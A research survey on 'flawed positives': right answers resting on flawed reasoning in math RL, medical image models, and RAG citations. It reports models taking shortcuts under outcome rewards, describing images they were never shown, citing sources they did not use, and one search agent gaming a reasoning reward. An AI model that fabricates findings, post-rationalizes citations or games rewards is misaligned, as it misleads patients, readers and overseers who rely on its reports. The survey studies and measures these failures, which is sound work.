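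If each step has a true score and the total mark is the sum of those scores, a learner can estimate the step scores from many totals. For example, suppose each step is worth 1 or 0, and a solution with steps A and C gets 2, one with A and D gets 1, and one with B and C gets 1. The first total shows that A and C are both worth 1, so B and D must be worth 0. The learner can then use the estimated scores with any method designed for step-by-step marks.

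With real data the estimates are imperfect. The error in predicting a model's average total is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × L / N),

where H is the number of steps, N is the number of marked solutions, and L grows slowly with the number of scoring rules the learner considers and the certainty required. C measures coverage. It compares how often the model takes a given step in a given situation with how often the data contain that step. If the solutions become twice as long and everything else stays the same, the guarantee needs eight times as many of them for the same error.

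The result depends on several conditions:

- The learner works from a fixed collection of solutions with total marks.
- The total is the sum of the true step scores.
- The true scoring rule is among those the learner considers.
- The collection contains the steps that the trained model will take, often enough to keep C small.
- An extra cost that grows as a power of the number of steps is acceptable.

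The coverage condition is hard for language models to meet. If the "situation" before a step is everything the model has written so far, then the last step and its situation together make up the whole solution. C will therefore be huge if the trained model writes solutions that were rare in the data. A huge C also makes learning from step marks harder, so the comparison still holds, but the guarantee is weaker for both kinds of marking.

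The condition about sums matters most for flawed positives. A final-answer check can satisfy it if only the final answer earns points, but then the theorem is about learning to get right answers. The check breaks the condition if the aim is to learn sound steps. For example, working for 36 + 59 that contains two cancelling errors gets full marks, and the learner could not work out what was wrong with it from any number of such total scores.

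Jia and colleagues also show how to derive rewards for individual steps from final outcomes when a program can finish a partial solution many times. If the chance of reaching the right answer is 40% before a step and 70% after it, the step's reward is the difference, 0.3. They prove that rewarding this difference leads to the best model, but rewarding the chance after the step may not. However, a lucky guess that raises the chance of a right answer by 30 points gets the same reward as a valid deduction that raises it by the same amount.

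*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that a model learning to check solutions with n steps needs about n/ln n times as many examples if it sees only outcomes and not where the errors are. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. This is consistent with the theorem by Jia and colleagues, which allows for an increase of that size. The estimate doesn't settle which labels are cheaper. In the GSM8K experiments by Uesato and colleagues, a human solution contained hundreds of tokens, or pieces of words, while a final answer contained between one and four, so a developer might get 6.7 times as many final answers for less money.

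### Right answers to olympiad problems

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, looked for flawed positives in solutions to much harder problems. Their dataset, MathOlympiadEval, includes 146 definite-answer problems from a Chinese olympiad's preliminary contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and an online forum. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained using reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked each solution in three rounds.

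The models got 117 of the 146 answers right, but the students accepted the reasoning in only 58 of those, or 49.6%. They accepted the reasoning for 28 of the 52 right answers from the Chinese contest, 30 of the 52 from the forum and none of the 13 from the IMO. (The paper's text gives 57.7% as the share of forum solutions that were flawed, but its table gives it as the share that were sound, which fits the total.) *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), another study with human graders, also found right olympiad answers with fallacious reasoning.

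One problem in MathOlympiadEval concerns a function f with f(0) = 1008. For every x, f(x + 4) − f(x) is at most 2(x + 1), and f(x + 12) − f(x) is at least 6(x + 5). The task is to find f(2016)/2016. The model assumed that f was quadratic, found one that fits, and got the right answer, 504.

A sound solution applies the first condition three times. Moving from x to x + 12 in steps of 4 raises f by at most 2(x + 1) + 2(x + 5) + 2(x + 9) = 6(x + 5). By the second condition, the rise is also at least 6(x + 5), so it must equal 6(x + 5), and each step of 4 must raise f by exactly 2(x + 1). Adding up the 504 steps from 0 to 2016 gives 504 for the ratio, without assuming anything about the shape of f.

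The model's shortcut is still a good way to pass a test. The question implies that there is only one answer, so any function that meets the conditions will give it. The shortcut fails as a proof because it assumes that there is only one answer, so it wouldn't help a mathematician who didn't already know that.

Another solution shows how strict the marking was. A station uses four passwords and each week picks at random from the three it did not use the week before. It uses password A in week 1, and the problem asks for the chance that it uses A in week 7. The model correctly reasoned that the chance of using A in a given week is a third of the chance that A was not used the week before. It worked through the weeks and got the right answer, 61/243. It then tried to confirm this with a general formula, but made two sign errors that cancelled out. The students marked the solution as flawed,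 though the model had already derived the answer correctly.

So the 49.6% is the share of right answers whose whole solution passed, and the share with at least one sound argument for the answer must be somewhat higher. Guo and colleagues blame outcome rewards for the flaws, but they did not test a differently trained model on the same problems, so they cannot show that a different reward would have produced fewer flaws.

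*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) suggests that memorization is another cause. It sorts solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning into six types and treats "miracle steps", where a solution jumps to the right answer without deriving it, as the most serious. Models could sometimes give the answers to such problems directly, which suggests that they remembered them. The paper acknowledges that this is only a correlation, since the problems may also have been simple or their answers easy to guess.

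### Comparing rewards on the same model

Two studies from 2026 give better evidence about cause because they trained the same models with different rewards. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could follow unfamiliar rules by changing a rule in each of 472 problems. For example, a prompt might say that addition comes before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14.

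A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with outcome supervision got 79% of the original problems right and 44% of the altered ones. With process supervision, it got 81% and 73%. A smaller Qwen model and a Llama model showed a similar pattern. Some outcome-trained models restated the new rule correctly but still calculated in the usual order.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a theorem about shortcuts. They assume that a shortcut predicts the reward on the training problems so well that real reasoning adds nothing, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Under these assumptions, training on outcomes favours the shortcut. More problems of the same kind don't help, because the shortcut works on those too.

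This theorem and the one by Wen and colleagues can both be true because they start from different assumptions. Wen and colleagues assume that sound reasoning earns more reward than the alternatives, while Chen and colleagues assume that a shortcut earns just as much. Which assumption holds depends largely on how varied the training problems are.

However, the altered problems are artificial, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. The normal order of operations is also a strange example of a shortcut, since it is correct in every ordinary problem. The experiment shows that outcome-trained models were worse at dropping the normal order when a problem required a different one, but it doesn't show that they reasoned badly on ordinary problems.

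Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, also used GSM8K, with a very small model of 0.5 billion parameters. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the human solution, with a penalty for solutions that were much too long. They tried this reward both alone and mixed with the outcome reward. They assessed how sound the written reasoning was on 45 problems, whether or not the answer was right.

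| Reward | Right answers | Sound reasoning on 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |

The process reward produced more right answers but less sound reasoning, although the paper's abstract describes the reasoning as more valid. The model could earn reward for each correct calculation even if the calculations did not fit together, and its solutions became long and sometimes contradictory. Adding a small outcome reward seems to have fixed this. But a model trained on a mixture with only 10% process reward got 49.3% of answers right, fewer than with outcome rewards alone, for no obvious reason. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

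*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also favours combining the two. Step scores can reward fluent solutions with wrong answers, so its method adjusts the scores according to whether the final answer was right. This improved accuracy on several sets of problems.

### Where the disagreements come from

The share of right answers with flawed reasoning ranges from under 4% to about 50% in these studies. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted and which problems they used.

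| Study | Problems | Who judged the reasoning | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | School word problems | Human raters, looking for major mistakes | 3–20%, depending on training and selection |
| *FAPO* | Problems used to train reasoning models | Qwen3-32B | 20–40% |
| Guo and colleagues | Contest and olympiad problems | Graduate students, who required every step to follow | 50% |

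Harder problems leave more room for gaps, and the graduate students graded more strictly than the raters who looked only for major mistakes. The password solution would probably have done better under the looser standard, because its errors came after the answer. These figures therefore don't show that flawed positives became more common between 2022 and 2025.

Automatic judges vary too. Guo and colleagues tested several on their dataset, using a score that combines the share of flawed solutions a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83% and QwQ-32B only 53%. *FAPO* reports that many judges were too critical and flagged harmless details such as unsimplified fractions. The paper's chosen judge, Qwen3-32B, did better, catching 91% of the flawed positives in a set of labelled solutions. Of the solutions it flagged, 85% were truly flawed.

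The two GSM8K studies reached different results on whether teaching the steps produces more right answers. Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference, while Palandye and colleagues found a gap of ten points. Uesato's model was 140 times larger and learned the steps by imitation. Palandye's was rewarded for matching calculations, which may help a small model that seldom reaches the right answer by itself. Neither result is enough to predict what would happen with a current leading model.

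Two papers disagree about whether flawed positives become a smaller share of right answers during training, and this conflict is harder to explain. *FAPO* reports that the share stayed at about 30%, while Wen and colleagues report a slow decline. Both used the same collection of training problems, but one trained a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics, and the other trained a general model with 32 billion parameters. They also used different judges. Having the same people label solutions from both training runs would show how much of the difference comes from the judges.

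Wen and colleagues report that reasoning improves under outcome rewards, but they describe the improvement as slow and difficult, and call for training methods that encourage sound reasoning more directly. The three-level reward is one such method, and it also raised the number of right answers. So a trainer who cares only about right answers may still have a reason to mark the reasoning, if a judge can do it accurately enough.

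## Right diagnoses from misread medical images

A doctor who asks a model about a scan may act on the model's description of the scan as well as its diagnosis. A false description can therefore do harm even when the diagnosis is right, and a grader who checks only the diagnosis would miss the false description.

### GPT-4V on a picture quiz

The *New England Journal of Medicine* runs an online quiz called the Image Challenge, in which readers look at a clinical picture and choose one of five answers. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 207 of these questions to GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. They asked it to describe each picture, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer.

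Nine physicians, each from a different specialty, answered the questions in their own field, first from memory and then with reference material. Afterward, they read the journal's official explanations and marked each part of GPT-4V's rationale as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time. The physicians scored 95.2% with reference material and 77.8% from memory, which is close enough to GPT-4V's score that the difference could be due to chance. But the physicians found flaws in GPT-4V's rationale for 35.5% of its correct choices (about 60 of 169). Errors in describing the image were the most common, affecting 27.2% of the correct choices. Errors in reasoning affected 12.4%, and errors in medical knowledge affected 8.9%.

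One question showed a patient's arm with two skin lesions, both caused by malignant syphilis, a severe form of the disease. According to a press release from NIH (2024), the US government's medical research agency, the lesions appeared at different angles, which made their colours and shapes look different. A physician would easily recognise that they had the same cause, but GPT-4V did not. It still cited several pieces of evidence for malignant syphilis and chose the right option. Its argument evidently did not depend on the lesions sharing a cause, and the quiz asked for only one diagnosis. In a clinic, the same description could lead a doctor to look for a second disease.

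Other errors ranged from trivial to serious. GPT-4V counted three CT images in a question that had two. In another, it chose the right answer without properly ruling out a condition that looks similar but has a very different cause.

Only one physician marked each rationale in the main analysis. When a second physician marked 34 of them, the two agreed moderately about the image descriptions (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The physicians who did best on the quiz tended to find the most flaws, so the others may have missed some.

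### Taking the image away

A physician who compares a model's description with the image can tell whether the description is true, but not whether the model's answer depended on the image. One way to test this is to remove the image and ask again. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models this way. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 Image Challenge questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from another medical journal, *JAMA*.

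Many questions come with a case history that points to the answer, so those results alone do not show that the models were guessing. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Random guessing would score 20% on these. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the pictures and 37.7% without them.

One of these questions asked only "What is the diagnosis?" and listed carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Without the picture, GPT-5 and two other models still chose the right answer, dermatomyositis, and chose it again when the researchers shuffled the options. GPT-4o replied that it could not see an image and asked for a description, which was the best available response but earned no credit under right-or-wrong scoring. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without pictures, mostly because it often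 refused to answer.

The other models seem to have used the lists of options as a clue. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without pictures fell to 20%, the same as chance. The model may have memorised some questions, or learned which answer usually goes with a particular set of alternatives.

Models also describe pictures that nobody has given them. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 about images from medicine and other fields without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. In a separate experiment on six widely used tests, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the images or videos. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image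 was missing and asked it to guess, so testing a model this way may underestimate how well it can do without the image.

When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that did not exist, it often named serious conditions, including melanoma and heart attacks. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive a false cancer diagnosis.

They trained a small language model that cannot process images on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a test it had not seen, it outscored the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. If such an explanation happens to match the X-ray, even a radiologist who compares the two will find nothing wrong.

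Asking the model what it relied on is not enough to show how it reached a diagnosis either. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions*, Sussan, Brawley and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4V estimate how much the image and the text contributed to each of 29 diagnoses. Its estimates for the image averaged 66%. The researchers acknowledge that they would need to test the model on the text alone and on the image alone to know whether such estimates are meaningful.

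### Swapping the image

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. GPT-5 chose dermatomyositis without a picture. When Gu and colleagues substituted a picture of endocarditis or lichen planus, it changed its answer to match, but with a picture of porphyria it wrongly answered dermatomyositis.

Gu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 40 questions, each with one that made a previously wrong option right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers take this as a sign that models rely on learned associations between pictures and answers, but accept that some of the new pictures may have been harder to read.

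The same figures show that GPT-5 often used the picture. A model that ignored the pictures would give the same answer to both versions of a question and be right on at most one, so its two scores could add up to no more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have got both versions right for at least 35% of the questions.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, used swaps to test openly available models on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They took the questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In one swap the correct answer stayed the same, and in the other it was reversed. A perfect reader would keep every answer after the first swap and change every answer after the second. Their swap score is

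share kept when the correct answer stays the same + share changed when it is reversed − 100.

A perfect reader scores 100, and a model that ignores the X-ray scores 0. All figures in the table are percentages except the swap score.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Kept when the answer stays the same | Changed when the answer is reversed | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
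| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |

(Gemma's swap score is slightly lower than its two rates imply because it did not answer every question.)

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed some answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it was reversed. A model given only the question text scored 55.3%, higher than either. The text-only model reached 91.8% on a group of questions where the finding was always present, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100% on that group.

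A model can get a low swap score by ignoring the X-rays or by misreading one of them, and either failure matters to a patient. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Steady answers, which Vardi and Sedoc's certificate rewards, can also be a sign that a model makes little use of the image. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that MedGemma-27B gave the same answer without the image 84–89% of the time, and suggests that this partly explains why rewording a question seldom changed the model's answer.

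The effect of a swap can also depend on the type of question. In one experiment in *ModaLens* (2026), every swap changed the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 65 percentage points on questions about disease but not at all on questions about anatomy. The overall drop of 12 points would have hidden this difference, so a tester should report results for each type of question separately.

### Scoring reasoning against an expert's

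Swapping an image tests whether the answer depends on it, but does not show whether the written reasoning is good. Physicians can judge the reasoning, but slowly. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, tried to automate this with MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions for which ten experts wrote step-by-step rationales. A language model grades another model's reasoning by comparing it with the expert rationale.

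With the expert rationales, the judge's scores correlated with human experts' scores at between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on which model it was grading. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell exactly together.) Without the rationales, the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.27. The judge was also far too generous, giving the twelve models average scores between 0.82 and 0.91 out of 1, while the experts gave them between 0.45 and 0.76.

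With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, grading took about 52 minutes and cost 80 cents, compared with about 62 hours for the experts. But the scores depend on which model is the judge. Larger judges scored one model's reasoning between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small ones scored the same reasoning between 0.70 and 0.89, even with the expert rationales to compare against.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a model's reasoning score could differ from its accuracy, and they describe a case where flawed reasoning led to a correct answer. But MedThink-Bench leaves out questions with images, so it cannot show whether a model misread a scan. Experts could write reference descriptions of scans in the same way. A model could still match one by guessing a typical description, so a tester would also need to swap the images.

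### When a correct diagnosis is enough

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first, and nobody sees the model's reasons. Outcome-only grading suits this tool because what matters is whether urgent patients are seen sooner and do better. A good record was likewise enough for the engineers who relied on unexplained warnings about pumps. The hospital should still try swapping the X-rays, because a model that relies on how doctors word their requests may do well at that hospital and fail at another where doctors word them differently.

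A tool that writes descriptions for patients' records needs a stricter test, because another doctor may use the description to judge whether a tumour has grown, or a surgeon may use it to plan an operation. A correct diagnosis does not make up for a wrong measurement or location, so someone has to compare the description with the image. When they find an error, they can ask whether it might lead a doctor to treat the patient differently. This test is more useful than a strict no-false-premises condition, which could reject a diagnosis because the model miscounted the CT images.

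Patients may rely on these descriptions too. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that people can often download their scans before a radiologist's report is ready, and increasingly ask AI models to interpret them. The researchers tested ten models from late 2025 on questions about back pain. The models' written advice was 88% accurate, but on three cases where they had to interpret scans without a patient history, they averaged only 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 4.

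In another case, the patient had ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The accompanying text mentioned a positive test for HLA-B27, a genetic marker associated with the disease. Most models made the right diagnosis, but they tended to miss or misread other problems that were visible only on the scan. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models were diagnosing from the text and inventing visual findings to match. They tested only five cases with images, all chosen to be difficult, so the results do not show how often this happens. But a model that relies on the text in this way could falsely reassure a patient who describes a fracture as a muscle strain. The models included a medical disclaimer in only 28% of their answers about images, compared with 83% of their other answers.

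Developers who train medical models often reward only the final choice. *Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025) trained a medical model on multiple-choice questions and warns that this format can produce flawed positives. When questions include images, such a reward encourages a model to use the image only if doing so improves its answers. If GPT-5's scores are a guide, using the image would raise the average reward by about 0.29 points on the 175 questions that need it, but by only 0.04 on the *JAMA* questions. A developer could instead pair each question with two images that have different correct answers, as with the altered accident files, and reward the model only if it gets both right.

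Defenders of outcome-only grading can reply that clinicians also often give poor explanations for correct diagnoses. A doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and struggle to say how. Jin and colleagues did not grade the physicians' rationales, so we cannot tell from their study whether the model's rate of flawed rationales, 35.5% of correct answers, is worse than a physician's. It would be unfair to demand better explanations from a model than from a doctor with the same record.

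But the reply does not excuse false descriptions. A radiologist who cannot explain how she spotted a fracture can still say which bone is broken, and a hospital would correct her report if it named the wrong one. She would also notice if the X-ray was missing, whereas the models Asadi and colleagues tested usually described one anyway.

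## Citations to sources the model did not use

Many AI systems search the web or a set of documents, give the passages they find to a language model, and have it cite them in its answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A reader can open a cited passage and check whether it supports the sentence that cites it, but she can't see whether the model used the passage to write that sentence.

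### Support and use

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) separate the question of whether a cited passage supports an answer from the question of whether the model used that passage. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a passage. There are four possibilities, because the passage may or may not support the answer and the model may or may not have used it.

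| | The model used the passage | The model did not use the passage |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage supports the answer** | The model reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin", answers from it and cites it. | The model answers from memory, then cites the same passage because it agrees. |
| **The passage does not support the answer** | The model reads that Bonn is no longer the capital, which helps it settle on Berlin, and cites that. | The model answers from memory, then cites "Berlin has the best night-life" because it contains the word "Berlin". |

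The two cases in the top row look the same to a reader. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also helped produce the claim. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then finds a source to match. Such a model is like Alfred, who had good evidence for a belief but held it for another reason.

Some researchers call a citation faithful if the source supports the claim, whether or not the model used the source. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) counts a medical model's citation as faithful if the cited observation implies the claim, so a citation added to justify an answer the model had already reached can get full marks.

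### Planting words in an unrelated passage

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a phrase from its answer into another passage and asked again. For example, they added the name "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When they asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model cited the Nixon passage alongside two others.

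When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from an unrelated question, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their main version has three steps:

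1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from one sentence to the end of a passage that the answer did not cite.
3. The model answers again, and the program checks whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

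The cartoon summary did not contain the answer, so the new citation is almost certainly unfaithful. The original citation may still have been faithful, because the model could have taken Ledger's name from the article the first time. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model that always answered from memory and then cited the most relevant passage would pass. The share of citations that move therefore measures how easily matching words attract a citation, and the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be higher or lower.

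Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been following instructions, since they had told it to answer only from the passages and one passage did contain the planted words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

### What would have happened without the planted words

A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which it does. In the main version this rate is zero, because removing the four words restores the original text. The model did not cite the passage when given that text, and it always gives the same answer to the same text.

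The control matters most when the program plants the words in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. Suppose an answer says that Ledger played the Joker, citing passage 1, and that the film came out in 2008, citing passage 3. The program copies words from the sentence about the Joker into passage 3. If the test counts any citation of passage 3, it will probably report a success, because the model was already citing that passage for the date.

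Counted this way, the citation rate was 100% without the planted words, because the program had chosen only passages that the model already cited. With the planted words, the model cited the altered passage 79–90% of the time, a drop of 10 to 21 percentage points. The high rate alone is therefore not evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

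This problem does not necessarily explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found, since they describe looking for citations attached to the copied phrase. Their rates may be higher partly because Command R+ cited about three passages per phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep the others. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original.

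### Training on answers alone

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, models that run their own searches before answering. Other researchers had trained all three from the same Qwen model, using RLVR with rewards for correct final answers. The training for one, R-Search, also rewarded steps in its searches. The table gives the percentage of claims whose citation moved to the altered passage in the main version of the test.

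| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents was clearly better than the base model. Chance could easily explain every difference except R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth.

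The study could have missed effects smaller than about 7 points, which is half the starting rate of 14%. The Search-R1 results on Natural Questions are compatible with a fall of 6.9 points.

The agents also could not run their own searches. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages so that differences in searching would not affect the comparison. This may have put the agents at a disadvantage. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. Its citations might be better or worse when it can run its own searches.

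Rewarding answers did little to improve citations, which is not surprising. Wen and colleagues' argument that answer-only rewards encourage sound reasoning depends on sound reasoning producing more right answers. But a model that cites the cartoon instead of the article about Ledger gives the same answer and earns the same reward, so training does not directly favour either citation.

### Changing or removing the source

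Another way to test whether a model used a source is to change the fact in it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages and asked the question again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the false value, and on memory if it gave the original.

Across six models with up to 15 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory. Among the Qwen models, the smallest had the lowest rate and the largest had the highest. The four largest models cited a source for 89–100% of their claims from memory, about as often as they did for claims from the passages.

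These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the dates. The largest Qwen model relied on memory for 8.5% of claims when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model may use its memory more when a passage looks wrong, so the test may create some of the behaviour it measures. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false value, gave the one it remembered, and objected to the source. That response would help a reader more than either value alone.

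Abbas and colleagues also tested standard programs that check whether a passage supports a claim. The programs could not determine whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. The researchers argue that a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with it, so the source passes the check. This may well happen in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain their result. They had removed the original value from every passage, so a good checker should have detected that the cited passage no longer supported a claim from memory. Their result is better evidence that the checkers miss changed dates.

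Other evidence suggests that models do use many of the sources they cite. In *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026), removing all the documents a model had cited lowered its accuracy by more than 24 percentage points on each of three question sets, while keeping only the cited documents largely preserved it. These averages don't show which individual citations the model could have done without.

A search agent can also use a document that doesn't support its answer. For example, a page that names a film's director may not give her birthplace, but the agent needs her name to search for it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted documents one at a time from what an agent had read and replayed the rest of its search. How useful a document looked on its own was almost uncorrelated (−0.026) with how much removing it harmed the search.

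### Tracing citations inside a model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the internal activity that leads a model to cite. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation.

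The model's decision to cite the document depended heavily on whether the name in the question, "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's activity at the point where it wrote the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that deciding to cite may be partly separate from producing the answer.

That conclusion is tentative, because they did not trace how the model produced its answers. The irrelevant documents were also randomly chosen facts, so looking for the name was a good way to tell the two kinds of document apart. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

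The work produced a way to adjust citations by strengthening or weakening the relevant parts of the model. Strengthening them restored more than 90% of missing citations in simple cases. Weakening some of these parts removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. On questions that needed several documents, strengthening raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

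Using memory does not necessarily make citations worse. *FACTUM* (2026) found that correct citations were associated with strong activity in a part of the model linked to stored knowledge, although earlier work had blamed that activity for false claims. A model may need background knowledge to recognise which passage supports a sentence.

### Tracing citations through a team of agents

Research reports add another difficulty, because several AI agents may handle the information before it reaches the reader. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three systems in which some agents search, others write notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. They traced each unsupported sentence to the agent that introduced the error.

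In Nvidia's AI-Q, the cited sources supported only 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final report, though it made mistakes less often than the agents that wrote notes. About 31% of the errors were claims that the agent's inputs did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a citation or relying on a note that had none.

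Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes on 50 research questions. They either told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation or gave it excerpts from the sources instead of the other agents' notes. Each fix raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70% without noticeably lowering report quality, but the margins of error were wide enough that chance could explain the gains.

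The method searches an agent's inputs for text that supports what the agent wrote, so it can show that the agent had support available, but not that the agent used it.

### Rewarding the use of sources

If rewards for right answers don't improve citations, a trainer can reward the use of sources directly. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes VERITAS, a method for training search agents. It gives 1 point for a right answer and up to 0.05 for reasoning that makes proper use of the retrieved text. Some versions give up to 0.02 more if the final answer appears in the reasoning before it.

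The best version of VERITAS, which doesn't score citations, raised average accuracy on seven question sets from Search-R1's 43.1% to 44.7%, and the average score for using retrieved text from 61% to 70%. The same reward model scored this use during training and in the final comparison, so part of the second gain may come from learning to write text that it scores highly. The reward model's judgments matched a human's on 91 of 100 examples. Like most judges, it evaluates only the text, so an agent that answers from memory could still earn the reward by writing as if it had found the answer in the sources.

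The method needed 27,000 examples labelled by another AI model, and the experiments ran on 32 high-end processors. When the researchers applied the new reward from the start, the score for using retrieved text reached 77%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They attribute this to the agent gaming the reward, and solved it by rewarding only right answers at first. Still, 43.3% is no worse than Search-R1's accuracy, so a developer who trusted the judge might prefer the earlier start.

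Other rewards test use by removing sources, which avoids the need for a judge. *SelfCite* (2025) scores a citation by how much the cited text affects the probability that the model will write the sentence:

reward = log(probability with only the cited text) − log(probability with everything except the cited text).

If the probability is 0.5 with only the cited text and 0.05 without it, the reward is log(10), or about 2.3. If the model can answer without the cited text and the probability is 0.5 either way, the reward is zero, even if the citation supports the sentence perfectly.

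Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, use a similar comparison to reward whole answers. They warn that a model can be "faithfully wrong" if it copies an error from a document, so they give the reward for relying on documents only when the answer is right. This kind of training improved scores by more than 3 points on a test of whether models rely on the documents provided. It requires training data in which someone has marked the supporting documents.

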